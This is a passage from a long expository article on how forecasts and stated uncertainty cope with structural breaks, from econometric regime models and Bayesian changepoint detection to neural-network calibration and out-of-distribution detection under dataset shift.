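The ten-observation window does so well partly because the table leaves out estimation error. The average of ten observations typically misses the true mean by 0.32σ, compared with 0.10σ for 100 observations. In calm times, a ten-observation interval of the mean plus or minus 1.645 estimated standard deviations covers only about 85% of outcomes. A forecaster can restore 90% coverage by accounting for estimation error, but the interval is then on average about 12% wider than one based on 100 observations.

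The width also becomes erratic. The estimated standard deviation typically varies by about 24% between sets of ten observations, compared with 7% between sets of 100. In about one set of ten in six, it is at least 19% too high by chance, so a rise that would be a clear warning in a set of 100 is routine.

Even when forecasters know the date of a break, they can sometimes do better by keeping some of the data from before it. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that soon after a break there is too little new data to estimate the new regime precisely. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, describes the trade-off, which the econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann analysed in 2007. Including old data biases the estimate towards the old regime but makes it less noisy.

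Suppose the mean shifts by half a standard deviation and the forecaster has five observations from after the shift. Using only those five, the estimated mean has an expected squared error of 0.20σ². Adding five old observations lowers the error to 0.16σ², but adding all 100 old observations raises it to 0.24σ². If the shift is only a quarter of a standard deviation, using all 105 observations is best, with an expected squared error of 0.07σ². *Boosting High Dimensional Predictive Regressions with Time Varying Parameters* (2019) gives this trade-off as one reason most work on macroeconomic forecasting uses the full sample. Using the full sample is sensible for small shifts, but it makes the interval slow to react to large ones.

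The best weights also depend on how the process changes. Pesaran, Andreas Pick and Mikhail Pranovich showed in 2013 that if parameters constantly drift by small amounts, the forecaster should give steadily less weight to older data. If the parameters instead jump rarely, the forecaster should weight observations equally within a regime but differently across regimes. Forecasters seldom know which case applies, or exactly when a jump occurred. A common compromise is to average forecasts from many window lengths, which Rossi reports works well in practice.

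Since late 2007, the US Federal Reserve's policy committee has published the typical size of forecast errors over the previous 20 years alongside its projections. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017) describes the method, which averages the root-mean-square errors of several official and private forecasters. The first figures covered roughly 1988 to 2007, so they included almost nothing from the financial crisis that was just beginning. The figures for 1996 to 2015 were substantially larger, especially for output growth and unemployment.

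Using a 20-year window amounts to assuming that such a crisis happens once every 20 years. If the committee keeps this method, the errors for 2009 will drop out of the calculation in 2030 and bring the published uncertainty down, whatever the economy is doing at the time. Committee members also say whether they consider uncertainty higher or lower than the historical average, which partly remedies the problem because their judgement can draw on news that isn't yet in the error record. In well over half of the releases between late 2007 and the paper's publication, most members said that uncertainty about the economic outlook was higher.

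### Why forecasts keep returning to the old average

Many forecasting models do not simply predict the average. They start from the latest observation and predict a partial return to the average:

forecast = θ + ρ(x_T − θ)

Here x_T is the latest value, θ is the long-run average estimated from past data, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the current gap that the model expects to remain next period. Econometricians call models of this form equilibrium-correction models. According to Clements and Hendry, the class includes ordinary regressions, vector autoregressions (which forecast several variables from one another's past values) and the large theory-based models that central banks use.

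If the true average moves from θ to θ\* and ρ stays the same, the expected error is (1 − ρ)(θ\* − θ) in every period until someone re-estimates the model. The model keeps predicting a return to the old average, as if the change were temporary.

Differencing removes θ from the forecast. Instead of modelling the level of x, the forecaster applies the same ρ to its latest change:

forecast = x_T + ρ(x_T − x_{T−1})

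Suppose ρ is 0.5 and average growth falls from 3% to −1%. The table shows what happens without noise.

| Periods after the shift | Actual growth | Original model's forecast | Differenced forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.75 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

Both forecasts miss the first outcome by two points. The original model then misses by two points every time, while the differenced forecast is exactly right because the latest data already reflect the new average. The differenced forecast doesn't require an estimate of the new average or an explanation for the change. If ρ had changed too, it would still make errors, but they would usually shrink quickly.

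Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, tested this on the UK recession. They fitted a model to GDP growth from the second quarter of 1989 to the end of 2007. It predicted each quarter's growth as 0.012 plus 0.537 times the previous quarter's growth, which implies a long-run average of about 2.6% a year. The model passed the usual statistical checks on these data. They then used it to forecast each quarter from the start of 2008 to the second quarter of 2011, using the actual figure for the quarter before. The forecasts failed badly during the recession, when output fell at an annual rate of about 9% at its worst.

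The differenced version predicted that growth would equal last quarter's growth plus half of its latest change. Over the first five quarters, Hendry and Mizon report a root-mean-square error of 0.122 for the original model and 0.062 for the differenced one, so differencing roughly halved the error. This ratio is more reliable than the individual figures, because 0.122 would mean a typical miss of about 12 percentage points, which seems too large for a series that fell by 9% at worst.

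The differenced forecast is less accurate than the original model when nothing shifts. With the correct ρ and a stable process, the original model's error is just the new shock, while the differenced forecast's error is the new shock minus the previous one, which makes its typical error about 41% larger. On the pre-2008 GDP data, the differenced forecast's standard error was 0.021, compared with 0.013 for the original model. Hendry and Mizon call the loss from unnecessary differencing relatively small, but a typical error about 60% larger in normal quarters is a serious drawback if shifts are rare.

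The benefit also varies. When Hendry and Mizon forecast Japanese exports from mid-2008 to mid-2011, differencing cut the root-mean-square error only from 0.124 to 0.098, and the forecasts overshot at turning points. Their original model was already close to a differenced one, so differencing had less to improve. The Economics Observatory article reports a much bigger improvement for UK productivity after the financial crisis. The UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, kept predicting that growth would return to its pre-2008 rate, but it did not. A method that replaces the old trend with one estimated from very recent data would have reduced the error from 3.63 to 1.21.

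Which method forecasts better also depends on the horizon. Clements and Hendry describe a comparison in which Norges Bank's model beat differenced forecasts over 12 quarters, but double-differenced forecasts did better when the researchers split the period into three and restarted the forecasts each time. Long horizons compound the extra noise in differenced forecasts, while frequent restarts make it more likely that a forecast begins just after a shift.

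After a break, differencing moves the centre of the forecast, but the width of the stated uncertainty still comes from the size of the errors in the old data. In the GDP exercise, the differenced model's standard error of 0.021 came from the years before the recession. A user who watched only the width would see no sign of the break, even though the forecasts had already adapted.

Some models do let the width vary. GARCH models, which are common in finance, raise the predicted variance, but only after large errors have occurred. Clements and Hendry class them as equilibrium-correction models as well, because the predicted variance then moves back towards a long-run average from the old data.

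Forecasts of UK money holdings show how badly intervals can fail when they are centred on the wrong value. In 1984 banks began to pay interest on some current accounts, which made people want to hold more money in them. Clements and Hendry used a model that left out this interest rate and was estimated on data up to mid-1985. Over the next four years, it repeatedly predicted falls in the real money stock during the fastest rise on record, and nearly all the outcomes lay outside its 95% intervals. When they used the same estimates in differenced form, the bias disappeared. They warn that the usual formula gives the wrong intervals for the differenced model, probably ones that are too wide.

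### When a break does not make forecasts worse

In Hendry and Mizon's simulations, a break badly damaged forecasts only when it moved the long-run average. A fall in ρ from 0.8 to 0.4 hardly hurt the forecasts when the average stayed at zero, but they failed badly when the same fall moved the average from 50 to 17. Hendry and Mizon also changed ρ while raising the model's constant term from 10 to 50, with values chosen to keep the average at 100. The forecasts again showed no obvious failure.

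More generally, Rossi argues that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasts to get worse. In one of her examples, an outcome equals β times the previous value of a predictor x, plus noise, and x averages zero. The forecaster ignores x and always predicts zero. The expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus β² times the variance of x. If β doubles from 1 to 2 while the variance of x falls from 4 to 1, the second term is 4 before and after. The relation between x and the outcome has changed, but the errors are no larger, so an interval that stays the same width is correct.

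Forecasts can also get worse while β stays the same. Consider a forecaster who ignores x, when β is 1 and the noise has a variance of 1. If the variance of x rises from 1 to 4, the forecaster's expected squared error rises from 2 to 5. A test for a break in β would not detect this covariate shift. The error rises only because the forecaster ignores x, since someone who knew β and used x would have an expected squared error of 1 throughout. Rossi concludes that anyone who cares about forecasts should monitor how well they perform instead of testing the parameters for breaks.

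Rossi's examples also show a limit of the location-shift theory. Hendry and his co-authors mainly ask whether forecasts are centred correctly, and by that standard a shift in the average is the most damaging kind of change. But prediction intervals can fail even when the centre is right. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation of the noise doubles, a 90% interval from the old data covers only 59% of outcomes. That is far more than the 9% covered after the three-standard-deviation shift, but the errors now average out to zero, so a forecaster who checks only for bias will miss the change.

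## Can a model learn from past breaks to expect new ones?

Prediction intervals fitted to past data usually assume no further breaks. If a series has already broken several times, a model can instead use those breaks to estimate how often they occur and how large they tend to be. It still can't predict when the next break will come, but its forecast can include the probability of one, as it could for a rare, extreme event drawn from a known distribution.

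### Regimes drawn from a common distribution

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, start by numbering the regimes in order. The number of the present regime is a hidden state, which the model has to infer from the data. In each period the process either stays in regime j, with probability p_j, or moves on to regime j + 1. It never goes back. Within a regime, each value depends on the one before:

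y_t = α_j + φ_j y_{t−1} + σ_j ε_t

Here ε_t is standard normal noise, so a break can change the level, the persistence or the noise.

The next assumption is that the parameters of every regime are drawn from one common distribution, which lets the model learn from past breaks. The model estimates the mean and spread of that distribution from all the regimes so far. If past regimes were alike, the estimated spread is small and the old data help predict the next regime. If they differed widely, the old data help little. Statisticians call this structure hierarchical because the distribution of the parameters has parameters of its own.

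The model also estimates p, the probability of staying in the present regime, from the lengths of earlier regimes and the age of this one. The forecast for the next period is then a weighted average:

p × (forecast if the present regime continues) + (1 − p) × (forecast if a new regime begins)

For the second part, the model draws the new regime's parameters from the common distribution. In a forecast h periods ahead, the weight on "no break" is p^h, so the possibility of a new regime matters more at longer horizons.

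A model can link regimes by drawing each one's parameters from a common distribution. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* that this makes a regime in the 2000s as likely to resemble the 1950s as more recent decades. A model by Gary Koop and Simon Potter instead centres a new regime's parameters on those of the regime before it.

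### A test on Treasury bill rates

Pesaran and colleagues applied their model to the monthly interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from July 1947 to December 1997 and found six breaks. The noise differed greatly between regimes, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points in the early 1960s and 1.6 between 1979 and 1982. They then forecast each of the next 60 months using only data up to December 1997.

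| Method | Root-mean-square error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Latest regime, with new breaks possible | 1.37 |
| Latest regime, with no new break | 1.58 |
| Five-year rolling window | 2.00 |
| All data since 1947 | 2.06 |

Allowing for new breaks also made the model's uncertainty estimates more accurate. Ideally, 10% of outcomes should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The actual share was 35% when the model excluded new breaks and 18% when it allowed for them.

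The improvement came entirely from the last two years, 2001 and 2002, after interest rates had begun to fall sharply. In those 24 months, the model without new breaks missed 16 times and the model with new breaks never missed. The published percentages imply that in the first 36 months, the model with new breaks did worse, missing 11 times compared with five for the model without them. All 60 forecasts start from the same month and follow a single path of interest rates, so the result is closer to one successful test than to 60.

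With Pesaran and colleagues' average estimates, their formula gives a regime that has just begun about a 2.8% chance of ending in any month. The chance falls to about 1.4% for a regime that has lasted 99 months, roughly the age of the latest one in December 1997. This decline is sensible if some regimes are more durable than others, but it also means that the longer a regime has lasted, the lower the probability the model assigns to a break.

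### Updating after each observation

A deployed system needs a way to revise its view of the present regime whenever new data arrive. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, provide one, which *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that Fearnhead and Liu derived independently in the same year. It tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last break. The hazard rate H is the probability that a run ends now, given how long it has lasted:

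H(τ) = P(a run lasts exactly τ) / P(a run lasts at least τ)

If the chance of a break does not depend on how long ago the last one occurred, the hazard is constant. A hazard of 1/250, for example, means that breaks are 250 observations apart on average.

The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, meaning the time since the last break. Before each observation, the current run either continues, with probability 1 − H, or gives way to a new run, with probability H, whose parameters are drawn from a fixed prior distribution. For each run length, the algorithm makes a forecast using only the data since the supposed break. When the observation arrives, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each run length by the density that its forecast gave to the observed value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The next forecast averages over all the run lengths, weighted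 by their new probabilities. In effect, the algorithm chooses how much past data to use and can shorten that window at once when the data suggest a break.

Adams and MacKay ran their algorithm on 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, whose average jumps when the drill enters a new layer of rock. The estimated run length dropped to zero near the visible jumps, and the predicted variance rose immediately after each one because the forecast then used very little data. They judged the match from plots and reported neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection delay. They also set the hazard to 1/250 themselves, so unlike the algorithm of Pesaran and colleagues, theirs detects breaks but does not learn from past breaks how often to expect new ones.

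### What a 2% chance of a break does to the forecast

Suppose a series varies around a known mean with normal noise of standard deviation σ. In each period there is a 2% chance of a break, after which a new mean comes from a normal distribution centred on the present one, with a standard deviation of 3σ. If there is no break, the next outcome has a variance of σ². If there is one, the variance is σ² + 9σ² = 10σ². Together they give

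0.98 × σ² + 0.02 × 10σ² = 1.18σ²

The forecast's standard deviation is therefore 1.09σ, about 9% larger than without breaks. The increase is the same in every period, including the one just before a break, so it accounts for the possibility of a break but does not indicate when one is coming.

Allowing for breaks also improves coverage little at the usual interval widths, since most of the extra variance lies in the extreme tails. The 90% interval is only 3% wider than that of a model that ignores breaks. If the mean then jumps by 3σ, the wider interval covers the first outcome after the jump about 10% of the time, compared with 9% for the narrower one. The 99% interval is 15% wider, and its coverage of that first outcome rises from 34% to 48%.

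Now suppose the next observation lands 3σ above the old mean. Under the old regime its density is 0.0044/σ, and under a new regime it is 0.080/σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a break has occurred is

(0.02 × 0.080) / (0.02 × 0.080 + 0.98 × 0.0044) = 27%

The table shows the calculation for one more observation. For simplicity, we assume that any further new mean comes from the same distribution as the first.

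| Observations | Probability that a break has occurred | Forecast's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1.09σ |
| One at +3σ | 27% | 1.68σ |
| Two at +3σ | 96% | 1.44σ |
| One at +3σ, then one at the old mean | 5% | 1.13σ |

After a single odd observation, the forecast becomes 55% wider, a much faster response than it would have if the model re-estimated one mean and variance from all the data. If that observation was only an outlier, the width almost returns to normal after the next one. The forecast is widest when the model is most unsure which regime it is in, and it narrows again as a break becomes nearly certain. An operator who wants an alarm should therefore monitor the break probability instead of the width.

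### When old regimes return

In 1988 the econometrician James Hamilton proposed a model in which the process switches among a small number of regimes and can return to earlier ones, as an economy moves between expansion and recession. Pesaran and colleagues treat this as a special case of their approach where the parameters after a break come from a finite list. This restriction leaves fewer parameters to estimate, which helps if regimes recur, but if they do not, the estimates are wrong and more data will not correct them.

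The 2% example shows both effects. If the model already knows that the only other regime has a mean 3σ higher, one observation at +3σ raises the probability of a switch to 65%, instead of 27%, because the model does not have to spread probability over other possible means.

But suppose the mean falls by 3σ, to a level not on the list. The new observations are very unlikely under the old regime and almost impossible under the higher one, so the model assigns nearly all the probability to the old regime. Its forecast keeps the old centre and width until someone re-estimates the model, however many observations arrive. Adding a regime with larger noise to the list would help, because that regime makes large surprises more likely in both directions.

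Hierarchical models cope better with breaks of a new size. If the mean in the example jumps by 10σ, far outside the usual range, the observation is still vastly more probable under a new regime than under the old one. But these models can fail when a break affects something they hold fixed. For example, Adams and MacKay modelled daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975 with a mean of zero and a variance that could jump. A lasting fall in the average return could show up in that model only as a change in volatility.

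### How much a few breaks can teach

Most series have very few breaks to learn from. Bauwens and colleagues looked for breaks in 39 quarterly US economic series from 1959 to 2011. They found no more than three in any series, and nine series had none under either of the two main models.

Two breaks in 200 quarters suggest a hazard, or chance of a break, of 1% a quarter, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 3.1%. If new means are spread as in the example, allowing for another break should therefore add anywhere from 1% to 13% to the forecast's standard deviation. The spread is even harder to estimate, because two breaks give only three regimes. With three means, the true spread could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 4.4 times the estimate. *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) notes that low hazards also make the forecast distribution hard to calculate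 accurately.

When data are scarce, the result depends heavily on the prior. In the example, a hazard of 0.2% instead of 2% lowers the break probability after the +3σ observation from 27% to 4%, and a hazard of 10% raises it to 67%. A forecaster who does not know how large breaks are might choose a very wide prior, with a spread of 30σ. This makes the forecast's standard deviation more than four times the noise, even before there is any sign of a break. It also lowers the break probability after the same observation to 6%, because a 3σ jump is weak evidence of a break when breaks are expected to be much larger.

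Pesaran and colleagues found that their results barely changed under most alternative priors. The exception was the setting that governs how much regimes can differ. Making it too small forced the estimated regimes to look alike. Bauwens and colleagues point out that the same model assumes a fixed number of breaks has occurred by the end of the sample. This can concentrate prior probability on a break in the last few periods, which is a problem because the forecaster needs to know whether one has just happened.

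### Do these models state uncertainty better?

Bauwens and colleagues tested the models on 60 US series (39 quarterly and 21 monthly), with forecasts from 1980 onwards. For each series, they compared the best model that includes breaks with the best that does not. The models without breaks included rolling windows, which adapt to breaks without modelling them.

For point forecasts one quarter ahead, the break models had the smaller error in 85% of series, though usually by less than 5%. Bauwens and colleagues then scored each forecast distribution by the density it gave to the actual outcome, a measure that is worse when the distribution is too wide or too narrow. Models without breaks scored better in about 80% of the quarterly series and at least 95% of the monthly ones, mostly because of rolling windows. Since the point forecasts were about equally good, they conclude that the difference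 must come at least partly from the width of the distributions.

The average differences were not statistically significant on either measure, and choosing the best model in each group after the fact makes both groups look better than they are. Restricting the comparison to forecasts from 2007 onwards, a period that includes the financial crisis and so might favour break models, narrowed the gap in the quarterly series, where models without breaks did better in 63% of cases instead of 80%. The monthly result hardly changed. One successful forecast of Treasury bill rates is therefore weak evidence that learning from past breaks improves stated uncertainty in general. However, Bauwens and colleagues used the same simple settings for every series, and they suspect that break models need more careful tailoring.

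### An investor whose model is too rigid

Leaving breaks out altogether has its own cost, which Qiu (2026), in *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks*, analyses for investors. A factor risk premium is the extra average return on shares with some trait, such as belonging to small companies. In Qiu's model the true premium drifts and occasionally jumps, but investors believe that it only drifts, and more slowly than it really does. They update their estimate with a standard method called the Kalman filter:

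new estimate = old estimate + K × (actual return − expected return)

The gain K is the share of each surprise that investors attribute to a change in the premium. They believe the premium hardly moves, so K is too small. If K is 10% and the premium jumps by three standard deviations of the noise, their estimate is still off by about one standard deviation after ten observations.

The investors' stated uncertainty does even worse, because the variance of the estimate in the Kalman filter depends on the assumed drift and noise but not on the returns. Once the variance settles at its long-run level, it stays there whatever happens, so the investors can be wrong in the same direction month after month without reporting any more uncertainty. Qiu assumes that they never revise the assumed drift, and defends this partly by arguing that people learn the frequency of rare jumps much more slowly than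 they learn the premium itself.

Qiu measures "mislearning" by dividing the density that a model with breaks gave to the latest return by the density that the stable model gave it, then taking the logarithm. In the 2% example, the observation at +3σ would score 0.29. The results on US share returns are mixed. For the factor based on company profitability, the break model put 10% of months in its break state. The average score in those months was 1.21, so the break model typically gave the outcomes more than three times the density that the stable model did. For the market as a whole, the break state covered 47% of months, and the average score in those months was slightly negative. A state that common looks more like ordinary alternation between calm and turbulence than a series of rare breaks.

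With controls for risk, high mislearning was associated with higher returns over the following 12 months, but not over three or six. The link with risk-adjusted returns disappeared when Qiu pooled 212 other portfolios. None of these tests measured investors' beliefs, so they show at most that returns partly fit the theory. The argument about the Kalman filter does not depend on these tests, and it applies to any deployed model that updates its estimates with a fixed assumption about how fast the world changes.

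### Could the break probability rise in advance?

A model can use data to warn of a coming break only if its hazard varies. With a constant hazard, the data can show only that a break has already happened. *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) extends the run-length algorithm to predict the time left until the next break. It shows that under a constant hazard c, the probability that exactly l more observations remain before the break is c(1 − c)^l, regardless of the data so far.

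The hazard could vary with the age of the regime. If regimes always last between 40 and 60 periods, with each length equally likely, the hazard is zero for the first 39 periods, about 5% in the 40th and 9% in the 50th. With new means spread as before, the forecast in the 50th period would be 35% wider than the noise alone. Agudelo-España and colleagues have in mind medical signals with a fairly regular rhythm, such as brain waves during sleep. Economic regimes seem to have no such rhythm. The six completed Treasury bill regimes lasted about 120, 37, 72, 156, 37 and 84 months. *BLAST* (2025), which applies the algorithm to images, recommends using any knowledge of how breaks arise to set the hazard, and calls a constant hazard a natural choice when there is none.

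The hazard could also depend on outside information. Pesaran and colleagues suggest using variables that track uncertainty about institutions or the likelihood of oil-price shocks, though they did not test this. In *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* (2011), an earlier version of their study, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues mention that such variables could also help predict the new regime's parameters, but they did not test this either.

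Suppose an indicator is on in 5% of periods, including those just before half of all breaks. If breaks occur in 2% of periods, the chance of a break is 20% when the indicator is on and about 1% when it is off. In the running example, the forecast's standard deviation would rise from 1.05σ to 1.67σ before half of the breaks. The indicator would give real warning of those breaks, but with four false alarms for each correct one.

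It is hard to know whether an indicator is this good. It must move before the break, not just at the same time, and the record must contain enough breaks to tell a useful indicator from one that matched by chance. If a series has broken twice, an unrelated indicator that gives a warning 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of having given one just before at least one of the breaks. A researcher who tries 100 such indicators should expect about ten to appear to have predicted at least half the breaks.

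## Do neural networks become less sure on unfamiliar inputs?

A forecasting model that uses only a series' past values can't detect a break until its first error. But if a regime change alters the loan applications or X-rays that a neural network classifies, the network's uncertainty could rise on the first changed case, before anyone knows the outcome. Whether it does depends on how engineers compute the uncertainty and how the new inputs differ from the old ones.

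### Getting uncertainty from a classifier

The last layer of a classifier computes a score z_k for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With two classes, only the gap between the scores matters, and the class with the higher score gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The largest probability is called the softmax confidence, and the network already computes it.

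Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that best fits some labelled cases held back from training. With two classes and T = 2, a gap of 3 between the scores becomes 1.5, and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. Scaling never changes the predicted class. With two classes, it also preserves the ranking of inputs from most to least certain, so it cannot help an alarm that checks one input at a time.

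Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. If engineers leave it on after training, repeated passes over the same input give different predictions, and the average is less confident when those predictions conflict. Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 passes for each picture. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, but found that five gave most of the benefit.

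The uncertainty of an ensemble has two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement

If two networks both give a borrower a 50% chance of default, the average prediction and each network's prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so disagreement is zero. If one network gives 99% and the other gives 1%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits are disagreement. This decomposition has the same form as the identity for panels of forecasters, with entropy in place of variance.

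A borderline applicant of a familiar kind should make every network in an ensemble unsure. An applicant unlike any in the training data may make the networks disagree, because they were not trained to treat such a person alike. They may still agree, however, since networks with the same design and training data can extrapolate in the same way. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tests disagreement scores as a signal of changed data and warns that the scores are not universally reliable.

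### Why confidence can grow with distance

Some networks become more confident as inputs move further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore divide into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.

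Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually reach one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the scores of classes i and j is

α (v_i − v_j)·x + (a_i − a_j)

where the v's and a's are constants for that region. The gap between the top class and any other grows in proportion to α, without limit.

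With two classes and a logit gap equal to α, confidence is 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10. The training data do not support the extra certainty, which comes only from linear extrapolation. Temperature scaling only delays the increase, since with T = 2 confidence reaches 99.995% at α = 20.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v in the final region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Confidence can still fall along the way, because the ray may first cross a boundary between classes. A moderate shift can therefore lower confidence even if a larger one would raise it. If high inflation multiplied every amount on a loan application by ten, a model whose inputs were all amounts of money could become more confident in its predictions for nearly every applicant.

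Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tried the construction anyway on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median scaling factor of 8.1. When they brought the scaled noise back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

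The same network did better on ordinary unfamiliar pictures. The last column of the table uses a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Pictures | Average confidence | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 (other kinds of objects and animals) | 76.4% | 72% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 67% |
| Smoothed random noise | 82.5% | 82% |

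Average confidence fell in every case, but it was higher on noise than on real photographs of other objects, so lower confidence did not mean a stranger input. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 76%. The training helped only with inputs that looked very different from the familiar ones.

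### Uncertainty that returns to the prior

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A rule called the kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, and in the usual choice the correlation fades with distance. Suppose the variance is 1 before any data arrive and there is one exact observation. At distance d from it, the remaining variance is

1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

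where ℓ, the length scale, controls how fast the correlation fades. With ℓ = 1, the variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Far from the data it returns to its prior value of 1, and a thousand more observations at the same spot would not lower it.

This behaviour depends on the kernel and its settings. With ℓ = 10, the variance at a distance of 2 is only 0.04, so the model would treat the same input as familiar. With a linear kernel, correlation does not fade with distance, and the variance grows without limit. The prior variance is also an assumption, and it may be too small for the new regime.

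Distance must also reflect meaningful differences between inputs. Engineers usually put a Gaussian-process layer on top of an ordinary network, so the layer measures distance between the network's internal features rather than raw inputs. If the network gives dogs and cats nearly the same features, the layer will treat a dog as another cat.

Ovadia and colleagues tested such a layer on CIFAR-10. It did no better than two other methods that add uncertainty only to the last layer, both of which did worse than plain softmax on shifted images. However, their kernel included a linear term, so this was not a clean test of whether returning to the prior helps.

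### Graded corruption in 2019

Ovadia and colleagues compared these methods as they made the inputs steadily worse. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and tested a text classifier on newsgroups it had not seen. In a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, they replaced values of the 26 categorical inputs with random ones at increasing rates, much as old categories disappear and new ones appear in practice.

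Accuracy fell as the shift grew, and calibration got worse for every method. The table gives the median and upper quartile of expected calibration error, in percentage points, across all the altered versions of each dataset. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Ad clicks: median | Ad clicks: upper quartile |
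|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

Temperature scaling worked well under mild shifts but much less well under severe ones, because the best temperature for the old data is too low once accuracy has dropped. Ensembles performed best on images. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from their size. On the advertising data, however, ensembles were slightly worse calibrated than plain softmax, although at most levels of shift they were better at ranking ads by how likely they were to be clicked. A bank's data resemble advertising data more than photographs, so the image results may be a poor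 guide for a loan model.

The text experiment shows more directly whether uncertainty rose enough to serve as an alarm. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the unseen newsgroups than on the familiar ones. In a test on DNA sequences from 10 familiar and 60 unfamiliar types of bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it was at least 90% confident.

### Real shifts and pretrained models

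Blur and random categories are artificial, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested shifts that happen in practice, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples from hospitals that stain them differently and retinal photographs from other countries. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Ensembles of just three networks were better calibrated after the shift than single networks, with or without further adjustment.

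Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, also improved calibration both before and after the shift. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the improvement to pretraining rather than size, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated.

They could also improve a single network by adding pictures of unrelated textures to the cases used for temperature scaling, labelled as equally likely to belong to any class. About one texture for every ten ordinary cases worked well. Among pretrained networks, this gave the best average calibration over familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks. But it often worsened calibration on familiar data and, for ensembles, on shifted data too.

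The trade-off on familiar data arises because the textures raise T, and the same T applies to every input, so confidence falls whether or not anything has changed. Training methods that discourage high confidence can have a similar effect. One combination halved the calibration error after the shift on two of the tasks, again often with somewhat worse results on familiar data. A network that is always less sure will look better calibrated once its accuracy has fallen, but this does not make a change easier to detect. The gains in calibration since 2019 therefore don't necessarily mean that networks have become better at detecting change.

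### The case against using classifiers as detectors

A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits an input. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising unfamiliar inputs, which means judging whether an input came from the training distribution at all. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these are different problems, so better methods of scoring uncertainty cannot fix this mismatch.

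A classifier can remain confident on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks, with almost the same confidence it had on real trucks. It had only learned features that separate cars from trucks, and on those features dogs resembled trucks. Large networks trained on ImageNet made a similar mistake with striped textures, which belong to none of their categories.

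A familiar input can also leave a classifier uncertain. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network divides its probability among them. Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores distinguish these photographs from pictures of new categories, and found an AUROC of only about 0.6. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so a useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

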